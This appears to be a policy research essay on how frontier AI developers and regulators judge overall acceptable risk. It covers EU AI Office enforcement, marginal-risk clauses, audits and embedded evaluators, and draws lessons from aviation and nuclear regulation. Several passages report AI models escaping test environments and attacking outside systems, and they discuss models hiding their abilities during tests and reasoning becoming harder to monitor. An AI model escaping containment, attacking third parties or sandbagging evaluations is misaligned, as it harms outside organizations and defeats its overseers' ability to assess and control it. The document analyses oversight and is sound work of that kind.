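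OpenAI calls the document that records its assessment a "Safety and Security Model Report", and notes that California calls such documents "Transparency Reports". But California's reports are public and can be short summaries, while the Code's are detailed and go to a regulator. OpenAI also publishes details of its assessments in system cards, which companies release alongside new models. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell which document contains the company's reasons for going ahead.

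Some secrecy is reasonable, because a full account of how attackers got past a biology filter would help the next attacker. But a developer could publish its rule for combining findings without giving attackers that help. Heron 2's developer, for example, could say that it accepts a total yearly chance of catastrophe of up to 1%, divided among five risks. Its estimates for each risk would be more sensitive, because they could show attackers where the safeguards were weakest, but the company could still publish their total.

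### When a competitor's model changes the standard

Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer can judge its model by the danger it adds given that competing models already exist (marginal risk), instead of by all the danger it could contribute to (absolute risk).

Suppose a rival's model would create a 1% yearly chance of a biological catastrophe if it were the only one on the market, and so would Heron 2. Most attackers who could succeed with one could also succeed with the other, so having both available raises the chance only slightly:

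| Models on the market | Yearly chance of a catastrophe involving them |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Either one alone | 1% |
| Both | 1.2% |

Heron 2's absolute risk is 1%, and its marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the company's limit is 0.5%, it fails on absolute risk but passes on marginal risk.

The case for the clause is that withdrawing Heron 2 would only reduce the chance of a catastrophe from 1.2% to 1%, and people would lose whatever benefits it offers. For a company that can't influence its rivals, this is a serious argument.

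But the rival can make the same argument about Heron 2. Each company then takes responsibility for 0.2 percentage points, or 0.4 together, while the public faces a 1.2% chance. Neither takes responsibility for the other 0.8 points. A regulator with authority over both models could remove the whole 1.2%, so it has much less reason than either company to accept the marginal comparison.

The first company to release such a model can't use this excuse. It might be outside the Code, or it might have underestimated its model. Every later developer can then point to that model, so the industry adopts the first company's mistake as its standard.

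A company can also build a marginal comparison into its thresholds, where it is harder to notice. If a threshold measures how much more a model helps people than other available tools do, every new rival makes the threshold harder to reach. OpenAI avoids this for its second CBRN tier by comparing the model with tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widely used. OpenAI's lowest cyber tier has no baseline date and refers to help "equivalent to publicly available resources". If those resources include models that anyone can download, the baseline will rise as those models improve.

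OpenAI's new framework has no clause about competitors, although the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework had one. If OpenAI ever invoked the older clause, it would have to explain how a risk it would otherwise have refused falls within the "acceptable risk levels" of the framework that California requires it to follow.

Anthropic's July 2026 policy has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Williams and Freund report that the company's Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk. thezvi describes the aim as being candid about the overall picture, including when a model is dangerous in absolute terms but adds little to the danger from others. Publishing both figures is better than publishing only the smaller one. With Heron 2, readers would see the absolute risk of 1% as well as the marginal risk of 0.2 points, and could ask whether the whole industry was taking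 too much risk.

Two CADE summaries of the AI Office's July 2026 meeting with signatories describe these clauses slightly differently. *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* refers to a provider "changing its safety approach" because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe models. The other summary refers to providers "advancing model capabilities" in response to such competitors. The first might involve removing a filter from an existing model, while the second might involve building a more powerful model than planned. A company could cite the same competitor as its reason for doing both, and each change would add to the danger.

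The Office wants to limit the clauses to "exceptional circumstances", but neither summary gives a test for these. A competitor's release of a model of similar ability should not be enough, because leading developers now release such models every few months and the exception would apply almost all the time. A stricter test might require the company to show that the rival's model is already causing the harm in question, that regulators can't get it withdrawn, and that releasing another model would barely increase the total harm.

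## Who checks the judgment, and against what?

Reviewers can usually check whether a developer followed its own rules for accepting risk. They have a much harder time showing that the rules were too lax or that the risk is too high, because no law sets an acceptable level of risk. The EU's AI Office has the widest powers, since it can test a model itself and order changes. An Illinois auditor and the state attorneys general mostly have to accept the developer's framework as written.

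### Three questions about one decision

Suppose the framework for Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, allows a release if the yearly chance of a catastrophe from each of four risks is below 1% and an oversight committee has reviewed the evidence. A reviewer could ask three questions about the release:

- **Compliance:** did the company follow its framework?
- **Adequacy:** is the framework good enough?
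- **Actual risk:** is the model's risk in fact acceptable?

The answers can differ. If the committee never met, the company broke its framework, even if Heron 2 is harmless. If the committee met and saw an estimate of 0.9% for each risk, the company complied, but the framework has a problem of adequacy because it set no limit on the total risk, which could be as high as 3.6%. A company could also write and follow a sound framework but still release a dangerous model because the model hid its abilities in every test.

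A reviewer needs the framework and the company's records to check whether the company followed the framework. To judge whether the framework is adequate, the reviewer needs a standard from outside the company. To judge the actual risk, the reviewer needs to know how dangerous the model is, which may require access to it. The reviewer also needs to know how much danger society should accept, and tests can't determine that.

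### What the AI Office can demand

The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists its powers as requesting information, obtaining access to models, requiring corrective or risk-mitigation measures, and imposing fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, far above the few million dollars that the state laws allow.

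The European Commission's *Article 91* provides the power to request the documentation a provider must draw up under the Act and any additional information needed to assess compliance. This could help in checking the overall judgment, because a signatory's Model Report may leave out how the signatory reached it. The AI Office could ask Heron 2's developer for the rule it used, the findings it applied the rule to, and the names of the people who agreed.

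If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, sets out the detailed rules. The Commission can ask for the weights, the source code, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company stop logging what the evaluators do, which makes it harder for the company to adjust its model to the regulator's tests.

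The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this work. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. The company can object to an expert by giving reasons.

The Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the evidence on its face shows a breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

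A company that builds a product on someone else's model can complain to the Office that the model's provider has breached its duties, including those in Article 55, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report that a committee approved a release without reading the evidence.

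### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its powers on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the Office. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, but that is too late, because a Commission spokesman had confirmed by August 26 that more than 30 companies had been sent requests (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, also said in an interview published on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The later date may come from a LinkedIn post she wrote the following weekend.

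Virkkunen later said that one set of requests, on safety, went to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and the other, on copyright and training data, went to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The safety requests covered three subjects:

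- **Security:** how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, and whether they run models in environments the models can't break out of.
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what companies do with safety recommendations from outside. The Commission enclosed guidance on how such evaluations should work.
- **Monitoring:** how companies track the use of a model after release.

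All three affect whether a model's risk is acceptable, but none is the acceptance determination itself. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55, so the Office may still have asked about that determination. Starting with security and evaluators' access makes sense either way, because the Office can more easily check whether a test environment is sealed than whether a company weighed its evidence well.

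The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. According to Euractiv, if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and fine the company if it ignores that one too.

Little is known about the replies. Before the formal requests, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, which the Office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. That judgment doesn't cover the replies to the formal requests.

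The same report said the Commission was investigating both companies over incidents in the summer. In July, an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organizations. These investigations don't necessarily involve formal proceedings, because the Commission can use its powers before opening any.

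Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers testing, including tests in which a model escapes. If they are right, the Office could not penalize a company for the unsafe test, but a company that signed the Code would still have to consider the escape as evidence of the model's tendencies before releasing it. The exemption would matter more for a model that a company never sells. The Code calls for an acceptable level of risk during development too, but the Act might impose no matching duty that the Office could enforce.

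### What the AI Office can conclude

Compliance is the easiest of the three questions for the Office to answer, because it receives each signatory's framework and Model Reports and can demand the records behind them.

The Office can also challenge a framework's adequacy, mainly under the Code's state-of-the-art requirement. If a framework contained no way of judging overall systemic risk, the Office could call it incomplete under Measure 4.1. A framework with a weak method would be harder to reject, since the Code doesn't describe a good method.

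Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Office has little power over the definitions it enforces. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive test or an adequate justification, and they can present these choices as technical when they are partly choices about values. In one of her examples, from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counted the model's refusals in a capability test as successes, assuming it could have done the tasks. This errs on the side of caution, and she considers it defensible. The same card reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI deployed the model anyway and treated its alignment, meaning its disposition to behave as intended, as the main safeguard, though another company could have decided to wait based on the same evidence.

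As a remedy, she proposes that the Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such choices arise. Companies would have to state what they chose at each point, but could still choose as they liked. The step from assessing separate risks to judging the overall risk would be an obvious entry. The list wouldn't make a bad choice a breach, but it would let the Office see which companies chose differently from the rest and ask them why.

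The Office's own tests can show how dangerous a model is, but whether they can support a finding against the company depends largely on how the company wrote its criteria. Suppose Heron 2's developer had released it with tier 2 safeguards, after a study in which novices completed 64% of the laboratory steps. The Office repeats the study with better methods, and novices complete 85%, well above the 80% at which tier 3 begins. Under the company's own criteria, tier 2 safeguards aren't enough, so the Office doesn't need its own view of acceptable risk. If the criterion had been that biology risk must be "moderate", the same result would have done little to show whether the company had met it.

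No such test exists for overall risk. The Office can measure how much Heron 2 helps with a pathogen and how far it gets into a simulated network, but it needs a rule for combining the results, either the company's or its own.

Virkkunen has suggested a simpler approach. She said in October that if a company says its system is very dangerous, it should naturally not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The principle is hard to disagree with, but a regulator that used it to choose cases would penalize candor. A company that published a frank estimate of its overall risk would attract the regulator's attention, while a competitor with an equally dangerous model and a vaguer report might not.

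The Office also has limited staff. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organization Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Virkkunen said that models are becoming harder to evaluate and that the work takes much expertise and time. The Office will probably repeat only a few of the companies' tests and rely on documents for the rest.

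### What an Illinois auditor and an attorney general can conclude

While Illinois's bill was in committee, the industry group TechNet objected to its yearly audits, which begin in 2028. TechNet representative Ninia Linero said private actors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety without established national standards or certifications, WTOP reported.

The best reply to TechNet is that the audit covers only whether the developer is complying with its own framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, described it that way, though he wasn't answering TechNet and meant it partly as a criticism. He said a company could do everything it promised in its framework and still release a risky model. He wants outside evaluators to judge when models are ready for release, which is the kind of determination TechNet was worried about.

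This reply works well for some frameworks and badly for others. If a framework requires a filter to stop 95% of dangerous requests in a specified test, an auditor can check the result without an opinion on AI safety. If it commits the developer to a holistic judgment of all the evidence, as OpenAI's does, the auditor has to decide whether the staff considered all of it or only skimmed it. TechNet's objection therefore has some merit, but developers can do a lot to meet it by writing criteria that an outsider can check. Even with such criteria, two competent auditors could disagree about which departures from a framework are material, because there are no common standards.

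OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies most likely to face an audit, both supported the bill, so they didn't consider this objection decisive.

Under the frontier AI laws, an attorney general could object that a framework omits a required subject, but not that it handles the subject badly. Evidence about a model's actual risk would matter mainly if it showed that the developer had misled the public, for example by reporting that novices got no real help from Heron 2 when the developer's own study had found that they did.

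| Question | AI Office | Illinois auditor, from 2028 | State attorney general, under the frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes, this is the main task | Yes |
| Is the framework adequate? | Yes, but mostly against general standards such as "state of the art" | Only whether it covers the required subjects | Only whether it covers the required subjects |
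| Is the risk in fact acceptable? | Can test the model, but has no set level to compare it with | No | No, though a false statement about the risk is a violation |

The columns for the auditor and the attorney general are similar because both start from the same statutes. The attorney general can act on a violation, while the auditor can only report it. Attorneys general can also sue under broader laws, some of which could let a court consider whether a company's safeguards were reasonable.

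### Who answers for the judgment inside the company

All these reviewers usually arrive after the decision. Commitment 8 of the EU Code concerns the people who make it and those who are supposed to question it beforehand. For Heron 2, the four responsibilities in Measure 8.1 might look like this:

| Responsibility | Who might hold it | Part in the release decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Head of research | Manages the risks and proposes that they are acceptable |
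| Support and monitoring | Chief risk officer | Helps the owner and checks the work as it proceeds |
| Assurance | Head of internal audit | Reports on whether the process and safeguards are adequate |
| Oversight | Risk committee of the board | Supervises the whole process |

The head of research may well want the model released, so the chief risk officer shouldn't also run research or product development. Otherwise the same person would be proposing the decision and checking it.

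Internal auditors can go further than the Illinois auditor because their task includes assessing whether the framework is adequate. If a framework has no sensible way of judging the overall risk, they can tell the board while there is still time to fix it. But they work for the company, and a board that wants a quick release can ignore them.

The European Commission's October report on Commitment 8 interprets these duties by their wording, the surrounding law, and their purpose. Purpose matters because a company could try to comply only on paper, for example by naming a chief risk officer who never sees the test results. That might fit the wording of Measure 8.1, but it would defeat the purpose. The report also covers Measure 8.3, which requires a healthy risk culture, in which the people responsible take a reasoned and balanced approach to risk.

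The framework must describe who holds each responsibility, which gives the AI Office a simple factual check on a decision that is mostly a matter of judgment. The office can ask whether the risk committee met about Heron 2, what it saw, and whether anyone disagreed, though it may not be able to show that the committee was wrong.

### The assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, two developers let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Martino Lena notes that he made this commitment only days after Anthropic declined to give the UK's AI Security Institute pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model. She uses the two decisions to show how much outside scrutiny still depends on what a company chooses to allow.

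Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff members had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If a delay meant that an assessor's objections to a release came out two months after it, customers would already be relying on the model.

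METR's staff at Anthropic are well placed to examine the company's overall conclusion about risk. They could compare what employees say about a model with what the company writes in its Risk Reports, and publish any disagreement. Whether OpenAI's four assessors can examine the overall conclusion depends on the agreed scope of each one's work. If one studied deception and another studied the model's internal workings, all four could publish favorable reports without anyone having looked at the total risk. Neither arrangement is known to let an assessor block a release.

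Working inside a company can also make an assessor look less independent. The Commission must consider recent contracts with providers when it appoints experts, so these organizations' agreements with developers could count against them. The AI Office is also developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, which it discussed with experts from 19 organizations in July. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. An assessor who needs the company's permission to enter the building may struggle to show it is free from operational influence, even if its reports are honest.

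Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Public officials would then have the kind of access that METR has at Anthropic, but the companies would not set the terms.

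## Should regulators prescribe a method, as other industries do?

Regulators in other industries have long dealt with products that carry many separate risks, and their rules for judging the whole product are more developed than those for frontier AI. Some rules only require a finding that the overall risk is acceptable, while others set numerical goals that engineers check by adding up the risks from possible accidents. Frontier AI regulators could adopt much of the procedure now, such as requiring companies to fix their method in advance and check whether their safeguards could fail together. Regulators have less reason to impose a single formula, because developers lack the failure data that makes such formulas useful for aircraft and reactors.

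### High-risk AI and medical devices

The AI Act already has a requirement much like the Code's for different products, namely high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, safeguards must bring both the residual risk from each hazard and "the overall residual risk" to an acceptable level. The article gives no method for judging the overall risk.

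Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define beforehand. This is stricter than the Code, whose drafters dropped their preference for numbers, but the thresholds apply to tests, not to overall risk. A provider might require its software to rank equally qualified men and women alike in 98% of test pairs and still have no rule for combining the risk of discrimination with the risk of a privacy breach. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Read literally, it could exclude a system's worst danger from the overall risk if the provider could do nothing to reduce that danger.

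Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, called the European Commission's original approach to acceptable risk unworkable. They wanted the law to include reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations, more stakeholder involvement, and guidance from regulators. Legislators softened one duty, so that providers must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" instead of as far as possible, but they still didn't define "acceptable".

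ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, specifies the procedure in more detail. According to *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, a manufacturer must record its method and criteria for judging the overall risk in its risk management plan. After finding each individual risk acceptable, it considers all the residual risks together and weighs them against the device's benefits. If the overall risk is too high, the manufacturer must add safeguards, change the device or restrict its use. If none of that works, it must abandon development.

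Under ISO 14971, the overall evaluation starts only after every separate risk has passed. That evaluation would be pointless if passing them all were enough to make the overall risk acceptable, so the sequence supports the whole-model reading of the Code.

The guidance that accompanies ISO 14971, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), warns that a manufacturer can't find the overall risk by adding up the individual ones. It gives three reasons:

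- Each probability belongs to a different harm, with a different severity.
- Some probabilities come from good data and others from expert guesses, and some, such as the chance of a software failure, may be impossible to estimate.
- The broad severity categories that manufacturers normally use can't be combined.

The guidance concludes that there is "no preferred way" to evaluate the overall risk and leaves the method to the manufacturer. The final decision rests on expert judgment, but the guidance suggests several ways to inform it. A manufacturer can plot every risk on a matrix and look for clusters. If many risks are close to the limit, the overall risk may be unacceptable even though each one is acceptable on its own. Where several hazards lead to the same harm, the manufacturer can combine their probabilities, because the severity is the same.

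It should also look for safeguards that interfere with each other. For example, a manual might require staff to always stay with an unconscious patient to prevent falls, but also to stand behind a screen during X-rays to limit their own exposure to radiation. Staff may be unable to do both. The guidance also recommends testing safeguards in combination, especially when one safeguard controls several risks. The developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, could do all of this without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

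Two other suggestions are harder to apply to frontier models. One is to compare the device with similar ones already on the market. This works when there are years of reports on how those devices have harmed patients, but a leading AI model's closest competitor may be a few weeks old. The other is to weigh the overall risk against the benefits. Patients who accept a device's risks usually get its benefits too, whereas the victims of an engineered pathogen might never have used the model that helped create it.

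### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

Aircraft certification uses a number for each danger, and regulators derived that number from a total. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on airliner systems, traces it to the British regulators who certified Concorde:

1. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about 1 per million flight hours.
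2. They estimated that about 10% of those accidents resulted from the design of the aircraft's systems. They therefore set a limit of 1 in 10 million flight hours for all catastrophic system failures together.
3. Analyzing every hazard to show that the total stayed below this limit proved "onerous and somewhat impractical". So they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, meaning failures of its systems that could cause such an accident.
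4. They divided the limit equally among the 100 conditions, which gave each one a limit of 1 in a billion flight hours.

An engineer who shows that every condition meets this limit doesn't have to add up their probabilities. In effect, aviation has a pass-all rule, but with limits strict enough to allow for the other risks. The rule depends on the assumed number of conditions. If an aircraft had 300, all exactly at the limit, their total would be 3 in 10 million flight hours, three times what the British regulators intended.

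The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. It doesn't treat the figure as a target accident rate, and it requires more than a calculation. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. And if experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below 1 in a billion isn't enough.

Engineers must also check any assumption that failures are independent. They look for causes that could disable a system and its backup together, including errors in design, manufacturing or maintenance, equipment installed close together, and outside events such as fires and bird strikes.

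One of the FAA's rules would be especially useful for AI safeguards. Suppose a crash requires two failures, and the first could go unnoticed for several flights. If engineers only multiplied the two probabilities, a very reliable first part could make up for an unreliable second one. The FAA instead tells them to assume the first failure has already happened. The chance of the second must still be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.

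A regulator could similarly ask Heron 2's developer to assume that the biology filter has failed without anyone noticing, and then judge whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. The developer wouldn't need to know how often the filter fails.

### How nuclear regulators use a total

Nuclear engineers go further and calculate a reactor's total risk of core damage. In a probabilistic risk assessment, they list the sequences of events that could damage the core, such as a broken pipe followed by a failed pump, estimate how often each would occur, and add up the results. If a reactor had three such sequences, with yearly chances of 3, 2 and 1 in 100,000, its total would be 6 in 100,000.

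The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares such totals with goals for the whole plant, whose history appears in the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*:

| What the goal limits | Level |
|---|---|
| Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident, for an average person within 1 mile | 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents |
| Risk of fatal cancer from the plant, for people within 10 miles | 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes |
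| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Large early release of radioactive material | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

The first two are the fundamental goals, but the agency uses the core damage and release figures as stand-ins because they are easier to calculate. Together, these figures imply that no more than about one core damage accident in ten should lead to a large early release. The agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted separate goals for preventing accidents and containing them, so that a plant couldn't have "great core protection but marginal containment performance". A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from relying almost entirely on one part of its safety argument, however strong that part seemed.

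Even so, the NRC licenses existing types of reactor by checking that the plant complies with detailed regulations, not that the total is low enough. Its commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. The agency uses the goals mainly to judge whether the regulations are good enough. Some other countries do set formal limits on such figures.

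### What a common method would improve

The most practical argument for prescribing a method is that regulators could then compare models. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Overall risk is even harder to compare, because two companies with identical test results could report different totals if one added its risks and the other assumed they overlapped.

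The best argument against prescribing a method comes from Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*. He wants companies to report their results in the same way but remain free to choose how they test, because different approaches may find risks that a single one would miss. This is convincing for evaluations but less convincing for combining separate risks into a total, since adding up the same four estimates in several ways won't reveal a new danger. Regulators could prescribe how to combine the estimates and let companies choose how to test.

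A common method would also be easier to enforce. The AI Office could measure a weak method against it, and TechNet's complaint about subjective audits in Illinois would be much less persuasive.

An auditor can check a company's arithmetic much more easily than the estimates it starts from. The NRC found this when it compared some past decisions with the safety goals it had adopted on a trial basis in 1983. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but that finding depended on how the staff applied the goals, viewed the uncertainties, and treated factors outside the goals. A prescribed formula for AI would similarly move much of the argument to the numbers companies put into it.

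Prescribing a method would also make it harder for a company to choose the one that gives the answer it wants. With an overall limit of 1.5%, Heron 2 would fail if its developer added up the four risks of 0.5% to get 2%, but pass if the developer assumed that all four catastrophes would happen together, which would make the overall risk 0.5%. A company that already knew the estimates could choose the assumption that let it release the model.

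The best reply is that a company can commit to a method in advance without the regulator choosing one. A manufacturer can still choose a lenient method from the start, so BSI overstates the benefit when it says that documenting the method and criteria in the plan "ensures an objective evaluation". The company must also commit before it sees its test results, which the Code doesn't guarantee.

### Why a formula could do harm

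The most serious objection is that there is too little data on rare harms. Concorde's regulators started with a known accident rate, and reactor engineers can often use failure records for pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby add that developers don't understand in detail how these models work, so they must rely on methods such as random testing and red-teaming, in which testers attack the model. They write that such methods "deliver very low confidence".

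Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this problem. Until 1975, they had no method for quantifying the safety of the most common type of reactor. When the advisory committee recommended numerical goals in 1979, it acknowledged that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision. It still thought the goals would give people a standard for that judgment.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest that a company could get more data by counting an incident each time a safeguard has to act. It could then set a target for the number of incidents. Several safeguards would have to fail before anyone was harmed, so the company could learn from frequent small events instead of waiting for a rare large one. However, the count would miss attacks that got past every safeguard unnoticed. The company could also use it to calculate a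 probability of catastrophe only if it knew how often the safeguards fail together. For now, the lack of data is a good reason not to make a release depend on a calculated probability of catastrophe.

A related objection is false precision. An estimate of 0.7% looks more reliable than "moderate", even if both came from the same guess. Numbers can also draw attention away from dangers left out of the calculation, and a very low calculated failure rate is little help if one of those dangers causes the failure. Bloomfield and Rushby write that engineers have traced modern aircraft accidents to errors in safety requirements, not to software that failed to meet them. Before the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the designers hadn't properly dealt with the hazard that a faulty sensor could trigger an automatic system that pushed the nose down.

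But a company can be just as wrong in words, and the error would be harder for readers to notice. A regulator could require a range instead of a single figure, along with the company's confidence in it. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to give both a judgment of how safe the system is and a judgment of how far to trust that assessment. The NRC's 1986 policy likewise uses average estimates but has staff examine the uncertainty around them. False precision is therefore a better argument against a rigid cutoff than against numbers in general.

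Component failure rates don't account for hostile users, who look for the moment when a failure would do the most damage. A filter that stops 96% of dangerous requests one day might stop almost none the next if someone publishes a way around it, so its past failure rate may be a poor guide to its future one. The NRC's advisory committee recognized a similar problem in 1980. It thought that sabotage, along with earthquakes and other complications, would make it hard to show convincingly that a reactor was much safer than the core damage goal, so it proposed a separate limit on large releases once the fuel had melted.

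Security engineers often handle this by specifying the attack a system must withstand, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a design basis threat. Regulators could do the same for AI safeguards, as the Code already does for theft of the model weights. For example, a rule could require the biology filter to withstand 20 experts for a month, and nobody would have to estimate how many such groups exist. Regulators would need to update the specification as attackers improved.

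Finally, a detailed rule could lock in a method before the science is mature. McDermid, Jia and Habli write that, to their knowledge, nobody has proposed an "underlying safety science" for frontier AI. Traditional safety engineering traces how particular faults cause harm in a particular setting. They point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home than in a factory. A general-purpose model has no single setting, so a method that suits one use may not suit another.

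The NRC's history shows how a premature rule can go wrong. Its 1986 policy proposed that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but didn't define "large". In 1993, after years of work, the staff concluded that any definition would make this guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was meant to support. The agency stopped trying to define "large" and later used the *early* release figure for operating reactors instead. The commissioners rejected a revised policy in 2001, so the 1986 version still stands.

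The agency could adapt because it had put much of the working method into guidance. The FAA also uses guidance for its one-in-a-billion figure, and lets manufacturers propose other ways to show that an aircraft is safe. The NRC tried out its 1983 goals for two years without using them in licensing. The AI Office could run a similar trial by asking signatories to calculate overall risk with a common method as well as their own, with no effect on releases. It would learn how far the results differed before deciding whether to prescribe a method.

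### Options between a formula and free choice

Regulators could use numerical risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, without asking a company to calculate the probability of a catastrophe before each release. The NRC does something similar when it uses core damage and release figures as stand-ins for its health goals. For Heron 2, with invented figures, it might work like this:

1. A regulator accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance that the model contributes to a biological catastrophe.
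2. Experts estimate that 100 groups a year would try to use it for an attack, so each group's chance of success must be below 1 in 100,000.
3. They judge that, with the planned safeguards, a group would exceed that chance if the model could guide novices through more than 80% of the laboratory steps.
4. The developer tests the model against the 80% threshold.

The estimates in the second and third steps would be very uncertain. But the experts could make them openly, before anyone had a particular model to release, and revise the threshold as evidence improved. The first step is a political choice. Bloomfield and Rushby note that Britain addressed tolerable risk through a public inquiry into nuclear safety, which led its safety agency to publish an account of how it makes such decisions.

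Second, regulators could require the company to state what it assumed about dependence among risks and among safeguards. Heron 2's developer would have to say whether it added the model's risks, multiplied the failure rates of its safeguards, or did neither. Wherever it assumed independence, it would have to give evidence, such as how many of the requests missed by the filter were caught by the monitoring system. Regulators could base this requirement on the FAA's existing checks for common causes of failure. McDermid, Jia and Habli suggest applying these ideas to AI guardrails, and identify a model's ability to speed up AI research as a possible common cause of several other dangers.

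Stating its assumption about dependence would take the company little extra work, because it can't combine its findings without making one. If it had no evidence about dependence, it could use the upper and lower bounds on the total instead. The statement would therefore be worth requiring even if regulators never prescribed a formula.

The most detailed proposals are for standard reporting. Christoph wants every evaluation summary to state which model version was tested, what access evaluators had, how they drew out the model's abilities, which statistical tests they used and which hazards they covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide, without repeating the work, whether to rely on the results. GovAI recommends a standard format for reporting how much a model helps people with biology. It also wants companies to name the action they will take when a model reaches each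 capability threshold. Neither proposal would by itself show how a company judged the overall risk, but the AI Office could add a line to the form for the rule the company used and the result.

The NRC adopted a fourth approach in March 2026, in a new rule for commercial reactors that companies can choose instead of the older licensing rules. Applicants propose their own measures of the plant's risk and the levels those measures should meet, according to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates. The rule's text in the eCFR, the online federal code of regulations, requires these levels to be "acceptable to" the agency. The NRC's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), draft guidance that was open for comment until September 21, describes approaches that the agency's staff would accept.

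The EU Code already requires each signatory to describe how it will judge the overall risk, but it does not have the regulator decide whether that method is good enough. The AI Office could start by publishing examples of methods it considers adequate and inadequate. Companies could still propose something better, but they would find it harder to defend a method that ignored the overall risk.

### What standards bodies are preparing

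A joint committee of two European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, is doing the main European work on standards for the AI Act, which includes risk management. Christoph reported in February 2026 that this work was aimed mainly at high-risk systems, not at general-purpose models. After delays, the organizations had adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to speed it up, aiming to publish by late 2026. Christoph called the Code "a bridge, not a permanent foundation" until harmonized standards arrive.

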